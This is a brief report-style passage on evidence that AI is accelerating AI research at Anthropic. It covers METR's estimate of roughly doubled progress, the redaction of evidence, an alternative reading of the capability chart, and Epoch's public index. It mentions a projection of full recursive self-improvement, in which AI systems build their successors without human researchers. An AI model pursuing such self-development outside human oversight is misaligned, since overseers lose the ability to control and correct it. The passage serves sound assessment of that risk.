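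The most direct evidence on the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, less than a year away.

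Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the report's chart of capability scores with different sets of models. The points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On Epoch's index of public models, progress up to September 2026 still followed the straight line that began two years earlier. An acceleration that began inside one company might take months to appear there, so the models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.
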